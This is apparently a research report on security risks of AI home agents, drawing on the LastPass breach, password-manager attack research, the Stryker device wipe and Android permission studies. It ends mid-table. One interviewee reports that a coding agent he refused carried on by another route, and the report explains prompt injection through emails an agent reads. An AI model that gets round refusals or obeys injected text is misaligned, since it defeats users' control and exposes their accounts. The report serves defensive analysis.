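Few break-ins have been recorded at companies that run home agents, because the agents are so new. Password managers and device-management systems have a longer history. A password manager keeps a person's logins in an encrypted file, called a vault, which opens with one master password. A device-management system lets an administrator set up, update, lock or erase many phones and computers from one place. A home agent with broad standing authority would have much of the same access as these two services, so this section describes how attackers got into them.

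### How intruders reached the LastPass backups

In 2022, intruders copied a backup of the customer database of LastPass, one of the most widely used password managers. The breach exposed the personal data of 1,631,410 UK customers. The fullest account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, fined the company's UK arm £1,228,283.

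LastPass kept its backups in storage rented from Amazon. To copy and read them, a thief needed an Amazon access key, a storage key, and a third key to decrypt the storage key. LastPass followed good practice by storing these keys in different places, and the thief needed two break-ins to collect them all.

The first break-in was through a software developer's work laptop. The intruder used a login the developer had already completed, including the second proof of identity, to enter LastPass's software development system and copy 14 of about 200 collections of code, along with the encrypted storage key. An Amazon alert revealed the intrusion on August 11, after the developer's account tried to run commands it had no permission to run. LastPass never learned how the intruder got into the laptop.

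The second break-in began the next day, on the home computer of a senior engineer in the United States. The engineer's version of Plex, a program for streaming films at home, had a serious flaw whose catalog number dates from 2020. The intruder used the flaw to install software that recorded keystrokes, which revealed the engineer's master password. The intruder then got past the second identity check with a stolen cookie, a small file that marks a device as trusted. The engineer was one of four employees whose work vaults held the third key, and the Amazon access key was in the same vault. LastPass also encouraged staff to link their personal and work vaults, so one master password opened both.

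LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18 in response to the first break-in. On August 20 the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's vault, and LastPass did not notice. Replacing a key does little good while an intruder can read where the new one is kept. The copying continued until September 22. Amazon's monitoring raised another alarm in mid-October, but LastPass's security staff did not hear of it for 18 days. Their colleagues had sent it to a mailing list made up almost entirely of people at a sister company, and nobody was sure who should investigate.

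The ICO faulted LastPass for letting senior staff open work vaults on their own devices and link their work and personal accounts. It accepted that banning both practices might not have kept the intruder out. LastPass's customers could not have prevented the break-in, however careful they were, because the intruder got in through an engineer's film-streaming software. A family that stores its logins with an agent's provider likewise depends on the security habits of the provider's employees.

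### What the encryption still protected

The intruder could read some of the copied data at once, but not the most valuable part.

| Data copied | UK customers affected | Could the intruder read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses and device internet addresses | 1,631,410 | Yes |
| Telephone numbers | 248,407 | Yes |
| Names | 159,809 | Yes |
| Physical addresses | 118,103 | Yes |
| Usernames, passwords and notes in vaults | 1,216,107 | Only with the customer's master password |

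LastPass did not have the master passwords, so nobody could steal them from its servers. The customer's device turns the master password into an encryption key by running it through a scrambling function many times. It then encrypts the vault with that key and sends LastPass only the encrypted version. The exception was the saved web addresses, which LastPass did not encrypt this way. A list of someone's bank, clinic and pension provider is useful to a swindler even without the passwords.

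This design counted heavily in the company's favor. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the contents of a vault or that customers had suffered material harm, and it rated the infringements as low in seriousness. The final fine was less than half the £2,696,745 it had first proposed.

A thief who has a copy of a vault can guess at the master password for years, because no server will lock the account after ten wrong attempts. Each guess must go through many rounds of scrambling, and more rounds make guessing slower. LastPass's default was 100,100 rounds at the time of the break-in and is now 600,000. If a thief's equipment can do ten billion rounds a second (an invented figure), it can try about 100,000 passwords a second at 100,100 rounds per guess, and get through the billion most common ones in under three hours. For an old account set to only 1,000 rounds, the same list would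 take less than two minutes. A random password of twelve characters, drawn from the 94 on a keyboard, has about 4.8 × 10²³ possibilities, and finding it at 100,000 guesses a second would take about 75 billion years on average.

In December 2022 LastPass told customers that guessing a master password would take "millions of years" if they had followed its default settings, and that those customers needed to do nothing. It advised others to consider changing their stored passwords. The estimate was reasonable, at least for passwords chosen at random. But customers had to work out which group they were in, and people are not good at judging how guessable their own passwords are. Changing the master password afterward did not help, because the old one still opened the thief's copy. The only remedy was to change every login in the vault.

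### Did anyone open the stolen vaults?

American investigators think a break-in at an online password manager led to the theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency from a San Francisco resident on January 30, 2024. Whoever has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money in it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), a colleague of the victim had saved the keys in a "secure note" in the password manager, then destroyed the paper they were written on. The complaint does not name the password manager, but KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, identifies it as LastPass.

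The agents reasoned partly by elimination. A preliminary analysis of the devices with access to the vault found no sign of a break-in, and the theft resembled others in which the victims' devices were also clean. The FBI had also told them that thieves had used data from several victims' stolen vaults to get into those victims' accounts. Two security researchers, Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan, had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after working with dozens of victims, all of whom had kept the secret phrase for their wallets in LastPass before the breach. According to KrebsOnSecurity, many also had fairly simple master passwords and old accounts with far fewer rounds of scrambling, which is what one would expect if thieves were guessing the passwords.

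The thefts went on for years. TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* follows more than $35 million in cryptocurrency through services that disguise its origin, including about $7 million from a wave it identified in September 2025. TRM sells this kind of tracing, and it has stronger evidence of where the money went than of how the thieves obtained the keys. LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity that law enforcement had not shown it conclusive evidence connecting any cryptocurrency theft to its breach.

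These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the ICO reported what its own investigation found in a case about UK customers, while the American agents drew their conclusion from a pattern of thefts. I think thieves probably did open some of the vaults, though the $150 million case is weaker evidence for this than the pattern is. The colleague described the master password as long and unique, which should have protected it from guessing. Perhaps it was easier to guess than the colleague believed, the account was old, or the thieves got the keys some other way. A forfeiture complaint also presents the government's side of a case rather than a court's finding.

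A household's exposure is the most it could lose through a permission before someone notices and stops it. Once a password vault has been stolen, revoking access doesn't remove the thief's copy. The risk lasts until the family has changed every login in the vault, and some of the other contents, such as a passport number or a note about somebody's illness, will still be true in ten years.

### Recovery and sharing as ways in

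The LastPass intruder took a copy of the data and left. *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption* (Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, 2026) considers a more powerful attacker, who takes over a password manager's servers and can make them send false data to customers' devices. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and USI in Lugano, studied three products with more than 60 million users between them. They found 12 attacks on Bitwarden, 7 on LastPass and 6 on Dashlane, most of which could recover passwords, and built working demonstrations.

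The researchers assume that an attacker fully controls the server, which is a lot to assume. They defend this mainly by arguing that the companies themselves promise security in that situation. Dashlane, for instance, has told customers that attackers can't steal their information "even if Dashlane's servers are compromised".

Some of the worst attacks exploit account recovery, which lets someone else open a user's vault if the user forgets the master password. In Bitwarden, accepting an invitation to join a group may also enroll the user in recovery by the group's administrators. The user's program fetches the group's rules and public key from the server. Anyone can lock data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. An attacker who controls the server can send back rules that switch recovery on, along with the attacker's own public key. The program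 then locks the key to the user's vault with the attacker's public key and sends it to the server, where the attacker unlocks it. This works even if the invitation is a genuine one from a family member.

LastPass had a similar weakness in the feature that lets a company's administrators reset an employee's password. At every login, its browser extension fetched a list of administrators and sent them the user's encrypted key, even if nobody had asked for a reset. The extension included this code even for users whose subscription did not include the feature. Sharing a login in Dashlane or LastPass creates a related problem, because the program gets the recipient's public key from the server, and a false key exposes whatever the user shares.

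The server could also weaken the protection against password guessing. It set how many rounds of scrambling Bitwarden's program used, and the program accepted almost any number. An attacker could cut the rounds from 600,001 to two and guess passwords 300,000 times faster. Bitwarden has since set a minimum of 5,000 rounds, which is still far below its default.

A household that helps an elderly parent needs a way to recover a lost master password. Schneier (2026), in *On the Security of Password Managers*, recommends his own program, Password Safe, which doesn't use the cloud and has no recovery features. That rules out attacks that depend on either, but a parent who forgets the master password loses everything in the vault. Keeping a written copy in a locked drawer allows recovery without a server, and for many families it may be good enough.

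The companies thanked the researchers but played down the danger. Bitwarden's *Security through transparency* describes a server takeover as hypothetical and points out that nobody has ever breached Bitwarden. It counts ten issues, which the researchers later split into twelve. Bitwarden had fixed or was fixing seven, and it accepted the other three as design decisions that the product needs. LastPass's reply, *Protecting Customers* (Rasmussen, 2026), says the findings concern account recovery, sharing and vault integrity. A LastPass spokesperson said the company's view of the risks might not match the researchers' severity ratings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Password Managers Allow Hackers to View and Change Passwords*.

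heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based Password Managers* quotes Dashlane as saying that an attacker would need complete control of the servers, great skill and "an extremely long timeframe". This is accurate for the flaw that Dashlane fixed in November 2025, since the researchers estimated that one such attack would take more than 126 days. It doesn't describe the attack on sharing, which needs only a user who shares something. When Scarlata and colleagues wrote their paper, Dashlane had no plan to fix that one.

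The full version of the study by Scarlata and colleagues adds results on 1Password, which OpenAI's agents can use to sign in. 1Password's security chief said the company's published design document already covered every kind of attack in the paper, according to Help Net Security's *Design weaknesses in major password managers enable vault attacks, researchers say* (2026). That disclosure suggests the company is candid, but the attacks may still work.

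Nobody has reported these attacks in use, and the researchers think most users would not be targets. I take the study more as evidence about a type of feature than as a warning about three products. Recovery and sharing both let a second party into the vault, as giving an agent access would, and in both cases it was hard to verify that party's identity.

### How Stryker's own system erased its devices

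Stryker makes medical equipment and employs more than 53,000 people. On March 11, 2026, employees in the United States, Ireland, Costa Rica and Australia reported that their work computers and phones had been erased overnight. The attackers seem to have used Microsoft Intune, the system Stryker used to manage those devices.

McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, reports that Stryker found no malicious software. Intune has a command that erases a device remotely, which companies need when a laptop is lost. The attackers apparently sent that command to every device the system managed. Analysts think that nobody broke into Intune itself. The attackers would have needed a high-level administrator account to send the command, which suggests that they stole an administrator's login or raised the privileges of a lesser account. An account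 at the highest level can also create new administrator accounts, which remain after the stolen password is changed.

The number of devices the attackers erased is unclear. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility and said it had wiped more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems. McCann cites a source who put the number in the "thousands". Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026), a law firm's briefing, first attributes the higher figure to Handala but later repeats it without attribution. Handala's figure would mean almost four devices per employee, which is possible if it includes servers, but a group that wants attention has a reason to exaggerate.

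The command also erased some employees' personal phones, including any personal data on them. These employees had enrolled their phones in their employer's system only to read work email, but enrolling also gave it the power to erase the phones. Mishcon de Reya recommends that the company manage only the work apps, so that it cannot wipe the rest of the device.

Something similar had already happened to schoolchildren in August 2024, when an intruder got into Mobile Guardian, a service that schools and parents use to restrict what children do on their devices. Singapore's education ministry said the intruder had remotely wiped the devices of about 13,000 students at 26 secondary schools. The ministry then removed the software from students' iPads and Chromebooks. This case is closer to household use than Stryker's, since many parents install software with similar powers on a teenager's phone.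 Parents usually think about whether such software is too strict, and probably less often about who else could send it commands.

Neither attack required skill with the devices themselves, because the owners had already installed software that would carry out the intruder's commands. A home agent that can lock and erase the family's phones gives an intruder the same kind of control over fewer devices.

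### Approval by a second administrator

A week after the Stryker attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice for organizations that use device-management systems. CISA (2026) recommends giving administrators only the access they need, by limiting which actions they can take and which users and devices those actions can affect. It also recommends requiring a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture, and a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as erasing a device.

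With this last measure, when one administrator submits the command, the system holds it until somebody approves it from a different administrator account. Mishcon de Reya thinks this measure would have significantly limited the attackers' ability to erase Stryker's devices all at once.

How well a second administrator's approval protects devices depends on how hard it is to take over both accounts. If an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each account in a given year, and the two events are independent, the chance of taking over both is 0.01%. But an intruder who can use one account to create another administrator can approve their own request, so the rule then adds very little protection. This is presumably why CISA wants the same approval to be required for changing administrators' roles and system settings, as well as for erasing devices.

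In a household with two adults, the same idea would mean that neither the agent nor either adult, acting alone, could erase a phone or remove a family member from the door lock. Few home products seem to offer this. A couple can come close by having one adult keep the password for an owner account while the other adult's phone receives the second proof of identity. If both adults keep all their logins in one vault that the agent can use, and the agent can also read the codes sent to their phones, then the agent has both the password and the code, and the calculation above no longer applies. Someone who lives alone would need a trusted relative to hold the second proof.

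Requiring a second person's approval can also delay an urgent response, such as when a thief takes one adult's phone while the other adult is on a plane. Because locking a phone is easy to reverse, one person, or even the agent, could be allowed to do it alone, while erasing the phone, which is hard to reverse, would require two people.

### How far the comparison holds for an agent

The protection that saved most LastPass customers would be hard to reproduce for an agent in the cloud. LastPass could not read the vaults because only the customer had the master password. An agent that pays bills while the family is asleep has to sign in without them, so some machine outside the house must be able to unlock the login. Hiding the login from the agent's model doesn't protect it from someone who controls that machine. The provider can reduce the risk by unlocking logins only on specially protected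 hardware and recording each use, but this is a weaker guarantee than not having the key.

Running the agent on a home computer avoids this problem but exposes the family to the kind of attack used against the LastPass engineer. A home computer running an old media program is not obviously a safer place for a family's keys than a large company's servers.

An agent's provider could recover from a break-in better than LastPass did if the agent holds access tokens instead of passwords. The mail service or bank can cancel every token it issued to that provider, possibly within hours of learning about the break-in, whereas nobody could cancel the vaults copied from LastPass. Cancelling tokens doesn't help with websites where the agent uses a stored password, or with anything the intruder has already read.

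The bigger difference is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads. A password manager fills in a login when the web address matches the one it has stored, regardless of the text on the page. Intune takes commands from administrators, so the attackers needed administrator access. An agent with the same powers might follow instructions in an email, so an attacker could use it against the family without breaking into anything.

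Unusual actions are also harder to spot when they come from a home agent. The first LastPass intrusion came to light because a developer's account tried to do something outside its permissions. That kind of alarm works well for an account with a narrow job, but a home agent might book a dentist appointment, dispute a charge and change the thermostat in one morning, so only a fairly strange request would stand out.

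The scale differs too. Someone who tricks one family's agent gets into only that family's accounts, which are worth far less to a skilled attacker than 30 million vaults. But the companies behind these agents are in LastPass's position, or a more exposed one. A single provider that can act in millions of people's accounts is worth a great deal of effort to attack. A family can lower the risk of its agent being tricked by being careful about what the agent reads. It can do little about a break-in at the provider except limit the provider's access to its accounts.

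### Are people still safer with a password manager?

Password managers are still worth using for most people, since the usual alternative is to reuse the same few passwords everywhere. Germany's federal security agency, the BSI, reviewed password managers in December 2025 and found room for improvement but no reason to stop using them, heise online reports. The Zurich researchers don't tell people to stop either. ITPro's *Researchers called on LastPass, Dashlane and Bitwarden to up defenses* includes a plea that providers "should not make false promises to their customers about security".

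I don't think this defense extends to agents, even though they also put many keys in one place and their makers can also say that customers were careless before. I use some invented figures below to explain why.

Suppose a family has ten accounts worth $1,000 each, and reused passwords give a thief a 2% chance of getting into each one in a year. The expected loss is $200. A password manager gives every account its own password and lowers that chance to 0.5%, which reduces the expected loss to $50. It also creates a 0.3% chance of losing all ten accounts together, which adds $30. The family's expected loss therefore falls from $200 to $80, even though it now has a small risk of losing everything in those accounts at once, which was very unlikely before.

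Now the family lets an agent use the whole vault, which creates another 0.5% chance of losing everything. The expected loss rises by $50, to $130, with no offsetting reduction, because the password manager has already dealt with the reused passwords. The time the agent saves may well be worth $50 a year to the family, but the good record of password managers is not a reason to accept the added risk.

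If the agent can use only two of the ten accounts, the same 0.5% chance adds $10 instead of $50. This assumes neither is the email account that can reset the other eight accounts' passwords.

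## Why do people grant more access than they mean to?

A family can limit the damage from a break-in or a tricked agent by connecting the agent to fewer accounts. Many families won't, including some that would prefer to. Over-granting means giving more access than a task needs, or more than the person would choose on reflection. Most of what researchers know about it comes from smartphones, where apps need permission to use the camera, contact list or location.

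Phones are a useful comparison because researchers have studied two ways of asking for permission on them. Until 2015, Android, Google's phone software, showed an app's permissions in one list before installation. It now asks about each sensitive permission when the app first needs it. Comparing the two shows which causes of over-granting the better design removed.

### A list before installation

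Under Android's old design, a user who objected to any permission an app requested could only give up the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users in September 2011 and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones the next month (*Android Permissions*, 2012). In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

In the laboratory study, researchers asked people to find an app for discount coupons and describe what they were doing. Once someone had passed the permissions page, they asked what it had said. Of the 24 people they counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know what the page was about. Two of this last group thought they were accepting legal terms. The sample was small, but the share who looked at the permissions was 17%, the same as in the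 survey, which used a different method and a different group.

Felt and colleagues also gave the survey respondents three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed. Only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included something correct. People often roughly understood what a permission allowed but were wrong about its limits. For example, the permission to make phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card (32%) as thought it let the app place calls (35%).

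The researchers then asked each laboratory participant whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing, and even a participant with some Android programming experience got it wrong. To be sure that an app can't send texts, a person has to know that texting has its own permission and notice that it is missing from the list. Agents' permission screens create the same difficulty, because a screen that lists access to email is unlikely to show that this includes the links for resetting other accounts' passwords.

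### What apps did with the permission

People who had accepted these lists knew little about what the apps did afterwards. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones with modified software to use as their main phones for a week. The software logged 27 million requests by apps for protected data or functions, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were harmless, such as checking whether the phone was online. Three-quarters of all the requests came when nothing visible showed the person that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

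The phones also took screenshots during some sensitive requests, such as those for location or text messages. At the end of the week, the researchers showed people these screenshots, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have prevented it. People said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." People would have blocked 43% of requests from apps they couldn't tell were running, compared with 29% of the others.

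The researchers chose the screenshots to cover a variety of apps and permissions, so the 35% isn't the share of all requests that people would refuse. Participants also gave up nothing by refusing in hindsight, and some were probably wrong about what an app needed. But the study shows that people had accepted a lot of access they objected to once they saw it used.

### Asking at the moment of use

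With the new design, a user can refuse one permission and keep the app. Two studies measured how people responded. In *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues had people install an app that detected their permission decisions and often asked straight afterward why they had made them. Cao, Xia and colleagues used a similar method with over ten times as many people in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (2021). Both teams included Google employees, who have an interest in the new design looking good.

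| | Bonné and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157, in the United States | 1,719, in ten countries and regions |
| Length | Six weeks | 30 days |
| Permission decisions | 2,676 | 36,152 |
| Refused | 16% | 16.7% |
| Granted to use a particular feature | 68% of grants | 37% of grants |
| Granted because the app might not work otherwise | 24% of grants | 25% of grants |
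| Granted because they trusted the developer | 32% of grants | 23% of grants |
| Refused because the app shouldn't need it | 41% of refusals | 23% of refusals |
| Refused because they could grant it later | 40% of refusals | 27% of refusals |

About half of the participants in the six-week study by Bonné and colleagues refused at least one request, so many people used the choice that the new prompts gave them.

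The same study contains the best evidence of regret. Right after granting a permission, people said they minded in 10% of cases. At the end of the study, the researchers asked how comfortable people would be with an app having a certain kind of data, without mentioning that the app already had it. In 29% of cases, people answered "not at all comfortable". The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later questions covered only four kinds of permission, included apps installed before the study, and described the access more concretely. For instance, the prompt might have asked about "storage", while the later question asked about pictures. The change of wording may explain much of the gap, which would suggest that many people hadn't known what they were agreeing to.

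Cao and colleagues found that people refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had. This is encouraging because it means many people were thinking about the request and not just pressing a button. But people still allowed nearly three-quarters of the requests they had not expected.

Cao and colleagues also report that people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app, compared with 15.4% of the rest. This is weak evidence that explanations halve refusals, because the study missed some refusals of explained requests. Some apps show their explanation on a separate screen, and if the user presses "Not now" there, Android's prompt never appears and the study doesn't count a refusal. The researchers found 540 such refusals in English alone, against 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded decision. Counting them would raise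 the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%. The true figure is uncertain because some of the 540 may be the same person turning down the same app repeatedly, but explanations may not have made people any more willing to grant access.

### What the new design fixed

A permission request usually interrupts something a person is trying to do. The people in the 2011 study wanted coupons, and most people in the later studies wanted to use a feature. A request at the moment of use makes it clearer why the app needs the permission, but it also comes when people most want to say yes. Some just want the prompt to go away. Participants gave Bonné and colleagues this reason for 10% of grants and 13% of refusals, so their answer may depend on which option is easier to choose.

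Refusing a permission used to mean doing without the app. People now lose less by refusing, and in the study by Bonné and colleagues, 40% of refusals came from people who expected the app to work anyway. But in both studies, about a quarter of grants came from people who thought the app wouldn't work without the permission. Some of them were presumably right, since a map can't show where you are without your location.

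The new design also made prompts rarer, which should make people less likely to tune them out. When Felt and colleagues did their study, about 90% of apps displayed permission warnings. Of the ten people who knew about the list but skipped it, three said they used to read it, including one who "just stopped doing that". Under the new design, people in both later studies made less than one permission decision a day. Bonné and colleagues suspect that people have still become used to requests for their location, but didn't test this.

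The technical names of permissions have improved least. "Read phone state and identity" is gone, but "storage" still doesn't make clear that an app can look through someone's photos. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* combined the permission settings of 4,636 Android users with 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people, and found several common misunderstandings about the newer prompts. Felt and colleagues had recommended describing what could go wrong instead of naming the resource, but screens that ask to connect a mailbox or calendar still name the resource.

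The prompt also appears only once, but the permission lasts. Someone who shares their location to find a restaurant may not realize that the app can keep checking it overnight. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that apps used sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds, so asking every time is impractical. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a compromise in which the phone asks again only when the circumstances change, for instance when the app is no longer on the screen. According to Bonné and colleagues, this method matched the preferences of 131 people much better than asking only once. It might also have helped Matt Robb, whose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages later covered an invitation to his building.

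People accept narrower permissions when the phone offers them. Android 10 added the option to share location only while using the app, and in the study by Cao and colleagues, participants with that version chose this option for two-thirds of the location permissions they granted. Participants would have liked the permission to be temporary in 24% of all the grants the researchers asked about. Later versions added a one-time option for location, microphone and camera, and now remove permissions from unused apps. So at least some over-granting on phones happened because the prompt had no option between yes and no.

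### Do people over-grant to agents too?

A user can judge a weather app's request for access by what the app is for. This is harder with an AI agent because the access it needs changes with every task, so the problem of granting too much access could be worse with agents.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person saw 20 tasks, such as filing taxes or booking travel, with the data that the assistant proposed to give to an outside tool. For each item, they could share or withhold it, and either make that choice permanent or be asked again next time. In five of the tasks, the assistant requested some data that the task didn't need.

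Only 3% of participants never granted more access than a task needed, and nobody got every decision right. Participants also withheld data that a task did need, but less often. They were careful with data they recognized as sensitive, and withheld a Social Security number 46% of the time even when the task required it. They were much less careful with unfamiliar items. They unnecessarily shared the name of a workspace in Slack, an office messaging program, 89% of the time, although that name is fairly harmless. This looks like the old problem with technical names, except that an agent can come up with a new name for every task.

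People shared unneeded data partly because they believed the agent. When they thought an unneeded item was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, but they also shared items they had correctly judged unnecessary about 38% of the time. Better explanations would not prevent the latter grants, because participants already knew the task didn't need the data.

No real data was at stake in the study, so people may have granted more access than they would at home. But the researchers asked them about privacy before the study began and warned them with every decision that the agent might request too much, which should have made them more careful. The researchers also decided what access each task needed, and a reasonable person might sometimes disagree.

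People were less willing to let the agent act alone on tasks where it mistakenly made unnecessary requests. On those tasks, 25.6% of people never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% on tasks without such requests. Some of this difference may arise because each person saw only five tasks with unnecessary requests and 15 without, and so had fewer chances to choose "always share" on the tasks with them. The result for "never share" is more convincing, because more people chose it at least once on the tasks with unnecessary requests despite having fewer chances to do so. The share who never chose it fell from 32% to 21.2%. The study can't show whether people stay cautious after they catch a mistake, because it compared the two kinds of task and did not follow people over time.

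### Could software predict what people want?

Since people find these decisions hard and tiresome, Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model could make some of them. They gave the model a person's earlier answers, some facts about the person, and the choices of people with similar preferences, and had it predict whether the person would share each item.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy |
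|---|---|
| No earlier answers from the person | 66.9% |
| Answers on one to four earlier tasks | 77.7% |
| All the earlier answers available | 85.1% |
| All the earlier answers, counting only confident predictions | 94.4% |

The confident predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, so a household that relied on them would still have to decide on the other three-quarters. If the model decided everything, it would share about 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold. It does worse for new users. People had agreed to share in 69% of the decisions used in the test, so a program that approved every request would have been slightly more accurate than the model with no history. The model is still preferable, because that program would never withhold any data.

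The test was also easier than real life would be, because Wu and colleagues left out every answer that included "ask me next time". Those made up more than half of people's answers, and excluding them left only the cases where people had a settled view. The study covered only data sharing, so it did not test whether a model could predict when somebody wants an email deleted or a coat bought.

A more basic problem is that the model learns from what people chose, which may not be what they would choose on reflection. If someone has been clicking "allow" all week because they were busy, a model that copies them will keep granting too much access, and they will no longer see the prompts that might have made them stop.

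### People who use agents at work

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from software practitioners who use agents every day to edit files and run commands on their computers. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

| What they said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
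|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They never give blanket permission | 22.4% |
| They would never give an agent email or other personal information | 58.9% |

The real situation is probably worse, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, 57% said they had turned down an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed in person could give details of a time they had. The practitioners in the new study were also volunteers, many of them recruited from the researchers' own contacts and online forums about AI agents.

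The interviews are more informative about causes. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. A third said he would not read anything with three hours left before a deadline. Nobody in the phone studies faced prompts nearly this often, so those studies probably understate how much repetition will matter for agents.

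One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Phones don't have this problem, because an app that is refused access to the camera can't use it. People who see an agent get around their refusals a few times could reasonably decide that refusing is pointless. This is one person's account, so it isn't clear how common the experience is.

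Software practitioners aren't typical householders. They know more about computers, and many keep backups and a history of every change, so they can undo most of an agent's mistakes. A family can't take back an email to the school. Most practitioners would refuse an agent access to email, which is among the first things a household agent requests. They lose little by refusing, since a coding agent can do its job without their email, whereas a household agent is much less useful without it.

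### Is a broad grant just a reasonable choice?

Perhaps people who grant broad access know what they are doing. Suppose an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take about 30 hours a year. If that prevented only one $50 mistake a year, almost anyone would be right to skip the reading.

The phone studies offer some support for this view. Wanting a feature was the most common reason for granting a permission, and people minded only 10% of their grants at the time. Cao and colleagues found that, of the 1,027 participants who had made more than ten decisions, 29% cared a lot about privacy but still refused less often than average. The researchers suggest that these people may choose their apps carefully and understand what they are granting. The evidence for this is thin, because people who cared more about privacy expected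 only slightly more of the requests they received (75%, compared with 69% for everyone else).

However, being busy is a reason to want fewer prompts, and a permission can be narrow without causing more of them. A family that lets an agent read its mail but not send any makes one decision, just as a family that allows both does. The first family might have to send a few messages itself, but it still avoids the 30 hours of reading prompts. The objection is strongest when a product offers only broad access or constant interruptions, but in that case a person's choice is weak evidence of how much access they would like the agent to have.

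An approval looks the same in the records whether the person made a choice or was just tired. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. They cite an experiment with 113 people in which participants approved most of the agent's overreach.

Two kinds of evidence would help distinguish fatigue from considered choice. If fatigue is the cause, people should approve more requests as prompts pile up during a day and become more careful after a break, even if the requests are equally risky throughout. A considered choice shouldn't depend on the time of day. An experimenter could test this by showing the same request to some people early in the day and to others late. Researchers could also mix in a few harmless requests that the task obviously doesn't need. Tired people would approve these about as often as the rest, while people making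 a considered choice would turn most of them down.

It would also help to ask people again a week later, when they aren't in the middle of something, whether they would still grant the same access. The wording would have to stay the same, which it did not for the question about regret in the study by Bonné and colleagues. Finally, a product could offer a narrower permission that takes no more effort to choose. If most people switched to it, as they did when Android 10 offered to share location only while an app was in use, the earlier broad grants would look less like a preference.

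The existing evidence suggests that both poor information and fatigue lead people to grant too much access. On phones, most over-granting seems to be a real choice based on poor information, since people responded to whether a request made sense but often misunderstood what it covered. Fatigue probably matters more with agents because the prompts come much faster. No published study seems to have run these tests on people using household agents, although the companies that make the agents could run most of the tests with records they already have.

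## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

When Android began offering narrower location permissions, most people who saw them chose them. An agent's user can make the same choice only if the service the agent uses offers narrow permissions. Many services don't, so the software around the agent has to impose the limits instead.

### The rule from 1975

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, gives every program and user only the permissions needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. That suits home agents, since nobody was attacking Matt Robb's agent when it gave out his address, or Summer Yue's when it deleted her mail. The rule also makes problems easier to trace. If only one program can add entry codes to the front door, a family that finds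 a strange code knows which program to check.

Least privilege depends on some of the other security principles reprinted in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017). Under one of these, "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses anything not expressly permitted. If a family forgets to permit something useful, the agent fails at a task and the family soon finds out. With a list of prohibitions, the agent can do anything the family forgot to prohibit, and normal use may never reveal the gap.

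"Complete mediation" means checking permission for every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the answer to an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. Choosing "Allow Always" stores such an answer.

Ordinary computers already apply least privilege to administrator rights. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) cites the sudo command and User Account Control in Windows, which give a user these rights temporarily. Microsoft similarly recommends that companies give each agent its own identity, a small role for each task, and extra rights only while a job requires them. It also describes a common way this goes wrong, in which a team gives an agent permission to read, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, grants broader access than necessary and never reviews that decision. In a home,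 this might happen when the internet stops working and somebody gives the agent the router's administrator password.

### One update request, checked three times

This example assumes a router whose maker issues access tokens for separate jobs, although many home routers have only one administrator password. An adult asks the agent to install the router update and grants it a one-week token to read the router's status and install firmware.

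That night, the model writes a tool call that names the router and the firmware. The permission checker compares the call with the household's rules. If the call passes, the software attaches the token and sends the request to the maker's service, which checks the token's scope and expiry date. The router then downloads the firmware and verifies its digital signature, a code that only the maker can produce, before installing it.

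| What the model requests | Permission checker | Maker's service, which checks the token | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
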